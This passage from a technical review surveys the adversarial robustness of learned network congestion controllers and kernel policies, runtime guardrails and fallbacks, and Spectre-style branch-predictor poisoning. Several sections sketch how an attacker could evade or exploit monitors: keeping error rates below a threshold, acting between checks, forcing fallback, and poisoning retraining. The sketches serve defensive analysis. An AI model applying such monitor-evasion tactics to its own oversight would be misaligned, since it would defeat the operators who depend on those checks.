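An attacker who shares a link with the sender can use up and release capacity, lengthen the queue, and cause packet losses. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) presents case studies of attacks on network systems that learn from data.

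This attacker cannot set each measurement separately, because the measurements depend on one another. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) points out that editing Sage's inputs freely can produce impossible combinations, such as massive packet losses on an uncongested link. A researcher can still edit the inputs to learn which ones the model relies on. To do the same, a real attacker would need control of the measuring software on the sender's machine, and could then probably interfere with the machine's traffic more directly.

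In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested learned and conventional controllers with both edited inputs and hostile network conditions. They describe the edited inputs as a diagnostic tool and treat the hostile conditions as ones that could arise naturally, without assuming a deliberate attacker.

Reproducing the conditions they used would take a lot of traffic. Available bandwidth ranged from 1 to 96 megabits per second and could change by an average of 48 at each step. On a 96-megabit link, an attacker would sometimes have to send 95 megabits per second to leave only 1 available, and anyone able to do that could slow down every controller just by keeping the link full. The results therefore show how well controllers cope with severe conditions, but not how much damage an attacker could do with little traffic.

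### What hostile conditions did to each controller

CCLab trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary observes the network and changes either one input or the available bandwidth, within set limits. An early version was designed to both lower utilisation and raise delay. Against BBR and Vegas, it lowered utilisation but also lowered delay, which might only have meant that the two algorithms were sending more cautiously. Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded the adversary for lowering utilisation and penalised it whenever queueing delay fell below its normal level.

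In the input test, the adversary altered the minimum round-trip time by up to 50% either way. In the bandwidth test, Chen and colleagues ran each controller on traces built against all six controllers tested and took the worst result. Dashes in the table mark combinations they did not test:

| Controller | Learned | Utilisation, normal input | Utilisation, altered input | Utilisation, random bandwidth | Utilisation, worst hostile bandwidth |
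|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Yes | 94.3% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.7% |
| Orca | Yes | 81.4% | 73.7% | 95.6% | 83.5% |
| BBR | No | 81.5% | 66.8% | – | – |
| TCP Vegas | No | 70.9% | 60.3% | 65.2% | 48.4% |
| TCP Cubic | No | – | – | 94.5% | 75.7% |
| TCP Illinois | No | – | – | 98.7% | 80.3% |
| TCP LP | No | – | – | 85.6% | 56.0% |

When an adversary altered the input, the learned controllers Canopy and Orca lost 3 and 8 percentage points respectively. Of the conventional controllers, Vegas lost more than 10 points and BBR lost 15. When the adversary could alter the input by only 5%, BBR lost almost 5 points and the other three each lost less than 1. Under adversarial bandwidth conditions, the learned controllers lost 7 to 12 points and the conventional ones lost 17 to 30.

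BBR is sensitive to this input because it uses the minimum round-trip time to calculate how much data fits on the link. In the earlier example, a reading of 10 milliseconds instead of 20 would halve the calculated amount. Orca has some protection because Cubic, which reacts to packet loss, still computes the window that the neural network adjusts.

Chen and colleagues say the learned controllers did better under hostile bandwidth because they reacted faster. On one hostile trace, the learned controllers' congestion windows varied about seven times as much as those of the most variable conventional controller, and Orca's window tracked the bandwidth more closely than Cubic's.

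TCP LP's 30-point loss occurred partly because it is designed to carry background traffic and yield to other flows. The hostile trace repeatedly raised and lowered the bandwidth, so a queue built up over several cycles. LP uses rising delay to detect competing traffic, so it cut its window sharply as the delay grew, even when capacity had returned. Orca used 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace.

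For four of the six controllers, the most damaging trace was built against a different controller, so an attacker might not need to know which controller the victim uses.

### Training Orca on hostile traces

Chen and colleagues then used adversarial training to improve Orca. They continued training the finished model on a mixture of traces, picking a hostile one 20% of the time.

| Test | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Queueing delay before (ms) | Queueing delay after (ms) |
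|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile trace | 85.49% | 91.66% | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| Random bandwidth | 95.58% | 94.65% | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| Synthetic traces | 94.11% | 95.12% | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Real-world traces | 83.21% | 83.89% | 29.4 | 30.1 |

Utilisation on ordinary traces changed by at most about one percentage point, but queueing delay on the synthetic traces rose by almost half. The retrained neural network is the same size as before, so each decision should take no longer.

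The result depends heavily on the share of hostile traces in the training mixture. Utilisation under random bandwidth fell to 82% when 10% of the traces were hostile, to 70% when half were, and to about 34% when 80% or more were. The same comparison gives 90.8% for the 20% mixture, which conflicts with the 94.65% in the main results. If the lower figure is right, retraining reduced ordinary utilisation by nearly 5 percentage points.

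The hostile trace in this test came from an adversary trained against the original Orca. Chen and colleagues do not report the kind of test NIST asks for, which would train a new adversary against the retrained model. The 6-point improvement shows that Orca learned to handle this kind of trace, but a new adversary might find other kinds that Orca still handles badly.

### Canopy: proving how the controller reacts

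Adversarial training covers only the conditions that the adversary finds. A formal certificate is a proof that the model behaves acceptably for every input in a given range. Yang and colleagues built such proofs into Orca's training and called the resulting controller C3. The final version of their work, *Canopy*, uses that title as the controller's name, but the figures in this part are for C3.

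The designer first writes down the required behaviour as properties. Yang and colleagues used two:

- The performance property says that the controller must not enlarge its window if queueing delay has been high for the last few steps, and must not shrink it if the delay has been low. On a scale from 0 to 1, "high" means at least 0.75 and "low" means at most 0.25.
- The robustness property says that if the measured delay changes by up to 5%, the window must change by no more than 1%.

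They trained a separate model for each property.

Abstract interpretation checks a property by passing a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For each neuron, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest values it could output. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its output must be between 1 and 4. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the window. If that whole range satisfies the property, the property holds for every input in the original range.

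The calculated range can be too wide because the verifier does not track how values are related. Suppose two neurons both output x, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the verifier calculates a range from −1 to 1. Dividing the inputs into five equal slices narrows this to between −0.2 and 0.2 for each slice. A model can therefore satisfy a property that the verifier cannot prove, but a completed proof is always valid.

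A simple pass or fail would give the model little to learn from, so the verifier returns the share of the calculated range that satisfies the property. If the window must not shrink and the calculated change is between −10 and +30 packets, the score is 0.75. Training then maximises

$$(1-\lambda)R + \lambda R_{\text{verifier}}$$

where R is Orca's usual reward and λ is the weight given to the proofs, normally 0.25.

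With five slices, training slowed from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2. The finished controller uses the same type of network as Orca and runs without the verifier. On links with large buffers, it reduced the 95th-percentile delay by 29% to 78% compared with Orca, but its utilisation was 7.5% lower on the most variable of these links because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. When Yang and colleagues added 5% random noise to the measured delay, Orca lost up to 18% of its utilisation, while the model trained for robustness lost at most 2%.

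### What the certificates leave out

The verifier could prove the performance property's high-delay rule at only 50% to 66% of steps and its low-delay rule at 62% to 71%. It could prove the robustness property at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. These certificates treat delay as a range but fix the other inputs at their observed values, so they do not cover an attacker who also changes the loss rate.

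Even a complete proof would not guarantee good performance. A controller that never changed its window would satisfy both properties, however much bandwidth it wasted. The performance property also does not cover moderate delays, or delays that move in and out of the high range. An attacker could send traffic in bursts to keep the delay changing so that neither rule applied.

A broader guarantee would have to cover a sequence of decisions, for example that the controller recovers within one second of a drop in bandwidth. C3 does not support such properties because proving them would require a model of how the network responds to each decision.

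### REGUARD: comparing a controller with the best alternative

Hè and colleagues developed REGUARD to find conditions in which a learned controller does badly but another algorithm does well. They measure this difference as regret. If J is a controller's total score under network conditions e, the regret of the learned controller π is

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

where Π is a set of alternatives. For Sage, these are BBR, Cubic and NewReno. The score at each step gives a weight of 0.60 to throughput and 0.25 to low delay, and subtracts 0.15 times the loss, with each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1.

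Suppose the network has no losses and Sage uses 10% of the capacity with no queueing. Sage then scores 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31. If BBR uses 95% of the capacity with a delay score of 0.8, it scores 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77. Sage's regret is 0.46, or about 60% of BBR's score. If the link failed and every controller scored close to zero, the regret would also be close to zero.

REGUARD trains an adversary to find conditions with high regret, and runs all four controllers separately under the same conditions. Any regret it finds is a lower bound on the avoidable loss, because a better alternative could only increase the regret. The proof that this bound is close to the true worst case assumes that the search is nearly optimal, which Hè and colleagues do not guarantee for any particular search.

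Reported losses range from 43% to 64% across Sage, the video-streaming controller Pensieve and the load balancer Park. Sage lost 63.8%, compared with 1.7% on ordinary traces. Its weakness was not hard to find, since random network conditions already produced a gap of 41%.

When bandwidth drops, Sage overreacts and then recovers slowly. In one example, bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. The window took more than nine seconds to return to half its earlier size, while BBR's took 50 milliseconds. If an attacker could cause this reaction with a short burst of traffic, the harm would last much longer than the burst.

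### Rules that correct the controller

REGUARD also uses the comparison to build guardrails. At each decision in a high-regret case, it checks what the better algorithm did and labels Sage's action as too aggressive, too cautious or acceptable. A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of measurements that predict these labels. One of the resulting rules tells Sage to push harder if all of these conditions hold:

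- Two measures of packet loss are in the top 5% of their normal values.
- The round-trip time is in the lowest quarter.
- The recent delivery rate is in the lowest tenth.

In other words, Sage has slowed down after a burst of losses, even though the short round-trip time suggests there is no queue. The correction moves Sage's action up or down by one fixed step, within its usual limits. If no rule applies, Sage's action is unchanged. General-purpose monitors in operating-system kernels also pair a check with an action, but REGUARD's rules are specific to one controller.

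The table shows the average gaps. Pensieve's figures are on a logarithmic scale, so they are not percentages:

| Controller | Gap on ordinary traces | Gap under hostile conditions | Share of gap closed in first round | Gap found by a new search after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85% | 1.24 |

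On ordinary traces, the rules reduced the remaining gap by 19% to 36%. They take up a few kilobytes of memory. Sage has 10 milliseconds to make each decision, and the rules increased the time it needs from about 4.1 milliseconds to between 4.8 and 5.0.

### Why retraining helped Orca but harmed Sage

Hè and colleagues also tried retraining, and found that it could worsen performance on ordinary traces. The gap grew by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about 15-fold for Sage. Sage's gap would rise from 1.7% to roughly 25%. Changing a neural network's parameters to fix one situation also changes how it behaves in others, whereas a rule leaves the network unchanged.

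A difference in training mixtures may explain why this result seems to contradict the success with Orca. Hè and colleagues describe fine-tuning on the difficult traces and do not mention mixing in ordinary ones. When Chen and colleagues trained Orca only on hostile traces, its utilisation under random bandwidth also fell, from 96% to 34%. Their good result came from a mixture in which 80% of the traces were ordinary.

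Orca continued to interact with emulated networks during retraining, while Sage learned from recordings of its own behaviour under difficult conditions. Those recordings may contain few examples of a good response. Cubic also gives Orca a reasonable congestion window to start from, and Orca's neural network can change it by at most a factor of four. Nobody has tested the two controllers with the same retraining method, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

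### Two measures of robustness

CCLab suggests that learned controllers are more robust than conventional ones, while REGUARD found that Sage can do far worse than BBR. Both can be true, because CCLab measures how far a controller falls below its own normal performance, and REGUARD measures how far it falls behind the best alternative. CCLab's results for Orca on two of the hostile traces show the difference:

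| | Trace built against Orca | Trace built against Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Orca's utilisation | 85.49% | 83.45% |
| Best conventional controller's utilisation | 95.84% | 83.60% |
| Orca's drop from its normal 95.58% (points) | 10.09 | 12.13 |
| Orca's distance behind the best alternative (points) | 10.35 | 0.15 |

The trace built against Illinois did more damage by CCLab's measure, but switching to a conventional controller would hardly have helped there. On the trace built against Orca, plain Cubic reached 95.37% utilisation with a shorter queue, so Orca's neural network made Cubic perform worse.

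Conventional controllers can also leave much of the available bandwidth unused. In *AdvNet*, Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) searched for network conditions that would harm these controllers' performance, varying delay as well as bandwidth. BBR fell 79% short of the available bandwidth, Vegas 85%, Cubic 46% and Reno 41%. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, since no controller can use new capacity before detecting it. But when they compared 17 Linux controllers with one another, in 448 of 544 tests they found conditions in which the chosen controller did worse than its rival. Hè and colleagues did not run their search against BBR or Cubic, so their results do not show that learned controllers have larger avoidable losses than conventional ones.

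For an operator deciding whether to replace BBR with Sage, the useful measure is the difference in their performance under the same conditions. The drop from normal performance is more useful for estimating how much an attacker could slow a service already running. These studies also give little reason to assume that a conventional fallback is safe under attack, since BBR did badly in both CCLab's input test and AdvNet's.

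### An attacker who knows the rules

REGUARD's rules are easy to read, which helps an operator check them but also helps an attacker who obtains them. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so an attacker can switch it off by changing a single measurement. For example, sending enough traffic to create a small queue could lift the round-trip time out of its lowest quarter and disable the rule that makes Sage send faster, though another rule might still apply.

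An attacker could also try to trigger that rule. Very short bursts can overflow a small buffer and cause losses without adding much delay. Sage would then send more data into a link that really was overloaded. Each correction is small, but Sage makes 100 decisions per second, so if each correction enlarged the window by 1%, it would grow 2.7-fold in one second. An operator could limit the number of consecutive corrections, but Sage's slow recovery can last more than nine seconds, so a strict limit would also remove some of the protection.

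Keeping the rules secret offers only modest protection. The thresholds come from measurements of the operator's normal traffic, and an attacker on a similar network could estimate them. The attacker could also learn about them from how quickly the sender recovers after each burst.

The best evidence of protection against such attacks comes from repeating REGUARD's search on the protected controller. The new adversary could learn from the rules' effects without reading the rules themselves. After one round of rules, it still found an average gap of 15.3% for Sage. Hè and colleagues added those cases to the training data and learned the rules again, and the gap fell to 3.8% after two rounds. A third round made almost no difference.

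That search looked only for harm to Sage, so it was not designed to find attacks that make Sage send more aggressively at the expense of other senders. The score also does not measure fairness between data flows, which Hè and colleagues leave to future work. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan found that in congestion control, tolerance of misleading signals trades off against fairness, delay and loss. A rule that makes Sage ignore some losses could therefore protect its throughput while leaving less capacity for other senders on the link.

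## Learned policies in the operating-system kernel: monitors and fallback

REGUARD's rules suit only the network controller they came from, but models could make many kinds of decisions in an operating-system kernel. Kernel researchers have therefore looked for a general way to check models and switch back to conventional code when a model fails.

### Why kernel developers distrust models

The kernel is the part of an operating system that shares the machine's hardware among programs. Its policies decide which program runs next, which data stays in memory and how much of a file to read in advance. Most are fixed rules that developers wrote by hand. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article by researchers who want to build an operating system around learned policies, notes that Linux still relies on a scheduling algorithm first proposed in 1995. It warns that a wrong decision in the kernel can be catastrophic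 and hard to detect, whereas a person can often spot a chatbot's mistake.

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, give four reasons for developers' reluctance:

- Training optimises a statistical score, which may not capture every bad state the system could reach.
- Developers can't easily reproduce or explain a model's decision, and a hostile program could influence the model so that it harms other programs.
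- Running the model takes time and memory.
- Collecting its inputs means adding measuring code throughout the kernel.

Their guardrail framework addresses the first three. They tested it on LinnOS, a version of Linux that predicts whether a storage request will be slow.

### How LinnOS avoids slow drives

A solid-state drive usually answers a read quickly, but it sometimes takes far longer because it is busy with internal work, such as reclaiming space from deleted data. The kernel cannot see this work. Many storage systems keep copies of each block on several drives, so an application could read from another copy (a replica) if it knew that the first drive was busy. Hao, Toksoz and colleagues (2020), in *LinnOS*, trained a small neural network for each drive to predict this:

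1. An application marks a read as urgent.
2. The network receives the amount of work now waiting at the drive. For each of the last four completed requests, it also receives how long the request took and how much work was waiting when it arrived. Long delays with little work waiting suggest that the drive is busy internally.
3. If the prediction is "fast", the kernel sends the read to the drive. If it is "slow", the kernel revokes the read and the application tries another replica.
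4. The application doesn't mark its attempt at the last replica as urgent, so the kernel always accepts it.

Each network has 8,706 parameters and takes up 68 kilobytes. A prediction takes 4 to 6 microseconds, and redirecting a read takes 15 microseconds. By comparison, more than half of reads in typical production use take over 200 microseconds.

The network can make two kinds of mistake. In a false submit, it sends a read to a drive that turns out to be slow, and the read is stuck there. In a false revoke, it redirects a read that would have been fast, which wastes only a few microseconds if another replica is free. Hao and colleagues therefore trained the network to avoid false submits. This cut the false-submit rate from 1.3–10.8% to 0.7–5.7%, depending on the workload and drive, and raised the false-revoke rate to 2.8–9.7%.

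To deal with the remaining false submits, the application also hedges, sending a second copy of any read that has not returned after a set time. On average, reads took 10% to 80% less time than with a common form of hedging alone.

### Six properties and four actions

Saxena and colleagues list six kinds of property that a guardrail can check:

| Property | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| In-distribution inputs | The model's inputs resemble its training data |
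| Robustness | Similar inputs produce similar decisions |
| Legal outputs | A decision stays within limits, such as the memory available |
| Decision quality | Decisions are good enough, for example better than random choices |
| Decision overhead | The model saves more time than it uses |
| Fairness and liveness | Every program gets a reasonable share and none waits too long |

When a check fails, the REPORT action records what happened and REPLACE swaps the model for a fallback. RETRAIN trains the model on newer data. DEPRIORITIZE lowers the priority of some tasks, or kills them, to free resources.

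A trigger determines when each check runs. It can be a timer or a call to a particular function, such as the one that makes the model's decisions. Keeping the trigger separate from the property lets a developer reduce overhead by checking less often. All guardrails share a store of counters and averages.

The framework is meant to compile these descriptions automatically into monitors that run inside the kernel, which can be kernel modules or eBPF programs. The kernel checks eBPF programs for memory errors and endless loops before running them. In their conference slides, Saxena and colleagues list seamless compilation and low-overhead tracking among the open problems.

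Proving properties during training, as Canopy does, often requires a mathematical model of the surrounding system. Saxena and colleagues argue that such a model is hard to build for an operating system and would only approximate its behaviour, so the kernel would still need run-time checks.

### The 5% rule for LinnOS

The example guardrail checks LinnOS's false-submit rate once a second. If the rate is above 5%, the guardrail sets the flag `ml_enabled` to false. LinnOS has to keep the rate up to date and check the flag before using a prediction. When the flag is false, reads follow the kernel's default policy.

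The published result is a single graph of average storage latency over time. The guardrail triggered partway through, and latency then fell below that of LinnOS without the guardrail. The experiment shows that fallback can help when a model makes ordinary mispredictions, but it included no attacker, so it doesn't show whether one could defeat the rule.

The threshold is also close to LinnOS's normal error rate, which reached 5.7% in the original tests. If each check covers 1,000 predictions, even a model with a true error rate of 4% would exceed 5% by chance about once in 20 checks, so the guardrail would probably switch off a normally working model within a minute.

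The published rule has no condition for switching the model back on. Once LinnOS stops using predictions, it also stops producing false submits, so a low false-submit rate would not show that the model had recovered. To detect recovery, the kernel would have to keep running the model in the background and compare its predictions with what happened.

### SOL's safeguards

An earlier framework, SOL, does keep testing a model after it stops using it. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) designed SOL for the management programs, or agents, that run on each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found 77 such agents and estimated that 35% could benefit from machine learning.

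SOL divides each agent into two loops that run in separate threads. The model loop checks incoming data, trains the model and makes predictions that each have an expiry time. The actuator loop acts on the latest prediction, or takes a safe default action if none arrives in time. When the model fails an accuracy check, SOL replaces its predictions with safe defaults but keeps training and testing the model. A separate check monitors the effect on customers and can stop the actuator regardless of the model's measured accuracy.

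Wang and colleagues tested three agents with injected faults and a deliberately difficult workload:

| Agent | Problem | Without the relevant safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor overclocking | Model always chooses the highest speed | Power use up 268% | Up 18% |
| Processor overclocking | Prediction delayed by 30 seconds | Power use up 36% | Up 3% |
| Lending idle processor cores | Misleading training data | Customer's slowest 1% of requests up to 40% slower | Less than 10% slower |
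| Moving data to slower memory | Rapidly changing workload | Performance target met 66% of the time | 90% |

This is much stronger evidence than the LinnOS graph, though it also involves no attacker. A model that always chooses the highest speed is easy to recognise as faulty, but an attacker could cause smaller errors.

Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each check to one agent, so it can't express a property that depends on several models, such as fairness among all running programs. They also say it leaves too much work to developers, who have to write the checks themselves. The extra code was modest in one case, the core-lending agent, which had 1,900 lines originally and 1,990 in SOL with the full set of safeguards. But deciding what to check may take more effort than writing the code.

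### Running the model outside the kernel

For a query optimiser, isolation means giving each tenant a separate model. In operating systems, it can also mean fault containment, which keeps a failure in one program from spreading to others. Ordinary programs run in user space, where a crash normally stops only that program, but a bug in kernel code can bring down the whole machine. SOL's agents run in user space for this reason and others, including ease of development.

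*Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for Linux. The model runs in a user-space thread, and a proxy inside the kernel passes it data and receives its recommendations. The thread can also use floating-point arithmetic, which most models need and which kernel code can't use directly. LinnOS avoids floating-point arithmetic by converting its parameters to integers, which reduces accuracy by less than 0.1%.

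The proxy has four modes. In emergency mode it ignores the model, for example when the load is very high or the recommendations are completely inadequate. In learning mode it tries the model's recommendations on some operations, and in collaboration mode it uses them for half. In recommendation mode it relies on the model fully, but only once the model has proved more efficient than the conventional algorithm. Dubeyko built a proof of concept to show the interface but did not measure its speed.

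Other kernel developers were sceptical. Kara (2026), of the Linux company SUSE, warned on the kernel mailing list that asking user space to make kernel decisions is prone to deadlocks and security problems. For example, the kernel may need to write data to disk to free memory, while the user-space program needs memory to decide how to write it, so each waits for the other. Mason (2026) argued that eBPF could already provide nearly everything in the proposal, and asked for a working case in which a model improves on the kernel's own decisions. When another developer asked for measured gains, Dubeyko replied that real uses would be the next step.

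Crossing between the kernel and user space also takes time. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) measures part of this delay in a system where a user-space language model chooses among scheduling policies that the kernel has already checked. Applying a choice by writing one number into kernel memory took 920 nanoseconds, while making the choice took 13.5 milliseconds. Scheduling events occur every 1 to 10 microseconds, so more than a thousand can pass before the model chooses, and the kernel keeps using the previous policy in the meantime.

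LinnOS can't work that way because it needs a new prediction for every urgent read. If sending the inputs out and bringing the answer back each took 920 nanoseconds, together they would add nearly 2 microseconds to a prediction that now takes 4 to 6. Waking the model's thread would add more time.

Isolation contains crashes, but it does not stop the kernel from using a bad prediction. In AKTS, a number that names no policy is harmless because the kernel falls back to its default method, as it did in all 60,217 of Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh's tests. But the kernel accepts any valid number, even one that names the wrong policy. In one test, three small language models each gave the same valid answer under high and low load, so they were right only half the time. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh designed, but did not build, a guard inside the kernel that could reset the choice.

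### What a monitor costs

Saxena and colleagues did not report how much time their guardrails take to run. The closest recent evidence comes from security monitoring. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, compiled rules about sequences of events into monitors inside the Linux kernel and found their overhead low enough for production use.

The acceptable overhead of a monitor depends on how often it runs. If a guardrail's monitor took 200 nanoseconds per event, it would lengthen a 200-microsecond storage read by only 0.1%, but would use between 2% and 20% of the time between scheduling events. Monitoring is much easier to justify for LinnOS than for a scheduler. A monitor in user space would be slower because every event requires a switch between the kernel and another program, as Galletta notes.

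The overhead also depends on the property being checked. LinnOS's 5% rule needs little more than a counter and one comparison a second. A robustness check that reruns the model on a slightly altered input would add another 4 to 6 microseconds to every prediction.

### Staying below the threshold

No published study appears to test an attack on a guarded kernel policy, so how well these monitors resist one is unknown. Galletta's security monitors do not show this either, because their threat model excludes attackers who try to evade known policies or attack the monitor.

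An attacker who shares a drive can influence LinnOS's inputs, because the last four completed requests may all be the attacker's. The 5% rule may not detect the harm, because it averages over all users. Suppose LinnOS makes 10,000 predictions a second, 400 of them for one victim. Even if it sends all the victim's reads to a slow drive, the overall error rate is only 4% if the other predictions are correct. An attacker could also lower the rate by sending many reads that are easy to predict.

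Tracking a separate rate for each tenant would expose this attack. The kernel would have to record which tenant sent each read, and rates for tenants with few reads would vary widely by chance.

The rule cannot detect false revokes, because the kernel never sends a revoked read to the original drive and LinnOS cannot measure whether it would have been fast. An attacker who caused only false revokes could slow other users' reads and add load to the remaining replicas without triggering the guardrail. *Denial of Deadline* (2026) describes a comparable attack outside the kernel, in which an ordinary user's valid requests overload a shared slow path in a system that runs AI models, and other users get less accurate results.

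One possible defence is to take a small random share of the reads predicted to be slow, send them to the original drive anyway, and measure how long they take. Some of those reads would be slow, but the kernel could then estimate the false-revoke rate. SOL's memory agent does something similar, observing a random 10% of memory regions at the highest rate to detect what its model misses.

### Doing harm between checks

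If the guardrail checks once a second, an attacker has up to a second before it can react, which is 10,000 predictions in the same example. Other safeguards leave longer gaps. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, Linux restores its default scheduler if a custom one causes an error or leaves a runnable task stalled. In the kernel source, Heo and Vernet (2022) cap the time limit for detecting a stall at 30 seconds.

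Checking at every decision would close the gap, but would add the monitor's overhead to every decision. The attacker can also repeat the attack if the system switches the model back on automatically. A fallback period of one minute would limit one-second attacks to less than 2% of the time. Doubling the period after each failure would reduce the harm further, but would keep honest users without the model for longer.

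### Forcing the fallback

An attacker may prefer to trigger the guardrail, so that everybody loses the model's benefit. How much they lose can depend on the fallback. In the original LinnOS tests, the average read took 1.3 to 6.5 times as long without LinnOS or hedging as with both. Falling back to hedging would reduce that to 1.1 to 4.9 times as long. Saxena and colleagues suggest a hedging-based fallback in their slides.

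Fallback limits the harm because performance is at worst that of the conventional policy, apart from the delay before the switch and the monitor's overhead. It suits kernels well because most conventional policies need little history and can take over immediately, whereas a database might first have to rebuild an index. But an operator who relies on the model to fit more work onto each machine needs enough spare capacity to run without it.

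The fallback trigger can be easy to exploit. Dubeyko's proxy may enter emergency mode when the load is very high, so a tenant might be able to switch off the model for everyone just by keeping the machine busy. Giving each tenant a separate model would not prevent this, because the load is shared.

### Retraining abuse and competing guardrails

Saxena and colleagues warn that malicious programs could trigger frequent retraining, and say that the process needs protection against this. Retraining LinnOS typically takes 15 to 20 minutes on ordinary processors, so a guardrail that triggered it after every failed check could keep a processor permanently busy. The new training data would also include the attacker's requests, which could let the attacker poison the model.

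Hao and colleagues' original schedule is less exposed. It checks the workload every few hours and retrains only if the boundary between fast and slow reads has shifted by five percentiles. This limits wasted work but could leave an outdated model in use for hours after a real change in workload. Using the fallback during that time would avoid the outdated model's mistakes.

DEPRIORITIZE carries a different risk. If an attacker causes a shortage, the guardrail may respond by slowing or killing someone else's low-priority task. Saxena and colleagues recommend this action only when fallback is not feasible, because it is so drastic.

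They also warn that correcting one guardrail violation can cause another, making the system oscillate between them. In their slides, they suggest lowering the priority of kswapd, the Linux process that frees memory, to reduce storage requests. That could leave too little free memory and violate a second guardrail's limit on memory delays. If the second guardrail then restored kswapd's priority, storage requests would rise again and trigger the first guardrail. An attacker would only need to push the system over one limit to start the cycle. A minimum time between actions would slow the cycle but also delay the response to a real failure.

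## Branch predictors: what isolating a shared learner costs

Kernel developers have little experience defending learned policies, but they have dealt for years with a learner inside the processor, the branch predictor. It guesses which instructions a program will run next, and all the programs on a processor core share it. Operating systems have had to isolate it in production since researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in 2018. The resulting slowdowns are documented, which is not true of newer learned components.

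### How a processor learns to guess

A branch is an instruction that can send a program to more than one place. The destination may depend, for example, on data still arriving from memory. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the destination and continues from there, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, it discards that work.

In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan describe the branch predictor as a group of small structures that learn from past branches. One tracks which way each "if" tends to go. Another, the branch target buffer, stores destinations. A third keeps a compressed record of the program's recent path, which the predictor uses to guess where indirect branches will go. The program computes the destination of an indirect branch as it runs. In a drawing program, for instance, one indirect branch might lead to the code for circles or squares.

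Most of these structures are tables, but some designs use perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, to predict "if" branches. A perceptron computes

$$y = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

where xᵢ is 1 if the program took the i-th most recent branch and −1 if it did not. The prediction is "taken" if y is zero or more. When the prediction is wrong, or y is close to zero, the processor adjusts each weight wᵢ by one, upwards if xᵢ matched the outcome and downwards if it did not. If a branch always goes the same way as the one two places before it, w₂ grows until it outweighs the others.

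### How one program's training affects another

Spectre variant 2 exploits indirect branch prediction. The Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* explains that affected processors do not fully distinguish one branch's address from another's. A hostile program can therefore train a predictor entry that another program or the kernel later uses. The victim then speculatively runs code at the wrong time. The processor discards the results, but any memory the code read leaves a trace in the cache, which the attacker can measure to infer the memory's contents.

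This combines poisoning with a timing leak, and it does much more harm than slowing a lookup, because an attacker with an ordinary account can read the kernel's memory, which may contain passwords. The predictor can also leak information when the attacker doesn't steer its predictions. If a program detects sudden mispredictions on branches it has run many times, another program has probably overwritten their entries.

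### What the kernel can do about it

The kernel cannot inspect or edit the predictor's entries. It can give the processor a few commands, or avoid using the predictor:

| Defence | What it does | When Linux uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB) | Clears what the predictor has learned about indirect branches | On switches between virtual machines, and for programs with restricted speculation |
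| Single-threaded indirect branch predictors (STIBP) | Stops one thread from controlling the predictions of another on the same core | For programs with restricted speculation, or automatically on some processors |
| Indirect branch restricted speculation (IBRS) | Stops less privileged code from controlling the kernel's predictions | On processors that support it well |
| Retpoline | Replaces indirect branches with return instructions, and traps speculation in a harmless loop | In the kernel, on vulnerable processors without suitable hardware protection |

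STIBP is necessary because many cores run two threads at the same time (simultaneous multithreading, or SMT), and clearing the predictor on every switch between programs doesn't protect a thread from the other thread running on the same core.

Like a constant-time index, retpoline gives up the benefit of prediction to remove the leak. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the enhanced version of IBRS on newer processors is more efficient than retpoline. Retpoline is also incomplete, because processors predict return instructions too. Trujillo and Yan recount that an attack called Retbleed exploited this on both Intel and AMD processors.

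### The 2018 dispute over STIBP

During the development of Linux 4.20, kernel developers turned STIBP on for every program, and the change also reached the stable versions that most people run. In *STIBP by default.. Revert?*, Linux's creator, Torvalds (2018), complained that nobody had mentioned how much it would slow things down. Performance fell by 50% on some workloads, so disabling SMT entirely was apparently better. Security-conscious users already did that, so Torvalds saw no reason to slow down everyone else.

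Kroah-Hartman reverted the change in the stable versions, citing "major slowdowns" in *Revert "x86/speculation"*. A week after Torvalds's complaint, Gleixner (2018), in *x86/speculation*, wrote a patch that by default protected programs that request it. *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance*, from Phoronix, reports that the final version also covered programs that sandbox themselves with seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a program can ask the kernel to do. Performance returned to normal in Phoronix's tests.

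The 50% figure comes from an email and is for the worst workloads, not typical ones. It still shows that isolating a shared learner can reduce performance more than not sharing the hardware at all.

Protecting only the programs that request it is a weak default, however, because few do. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, which describes a working attack by one program on another, found only one program that enabled IBPB, Google Chrome. Programs that handle secrets, such as sudo, did not. Enabling IBPB would not have stopped this attack, because it left some predictions in place on the affected Intel processors. Intel fixed that in 2024 with an update to its microcode, the low-level instructions built into the processor.

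### Branch Privilege Injection: labels that arrive late

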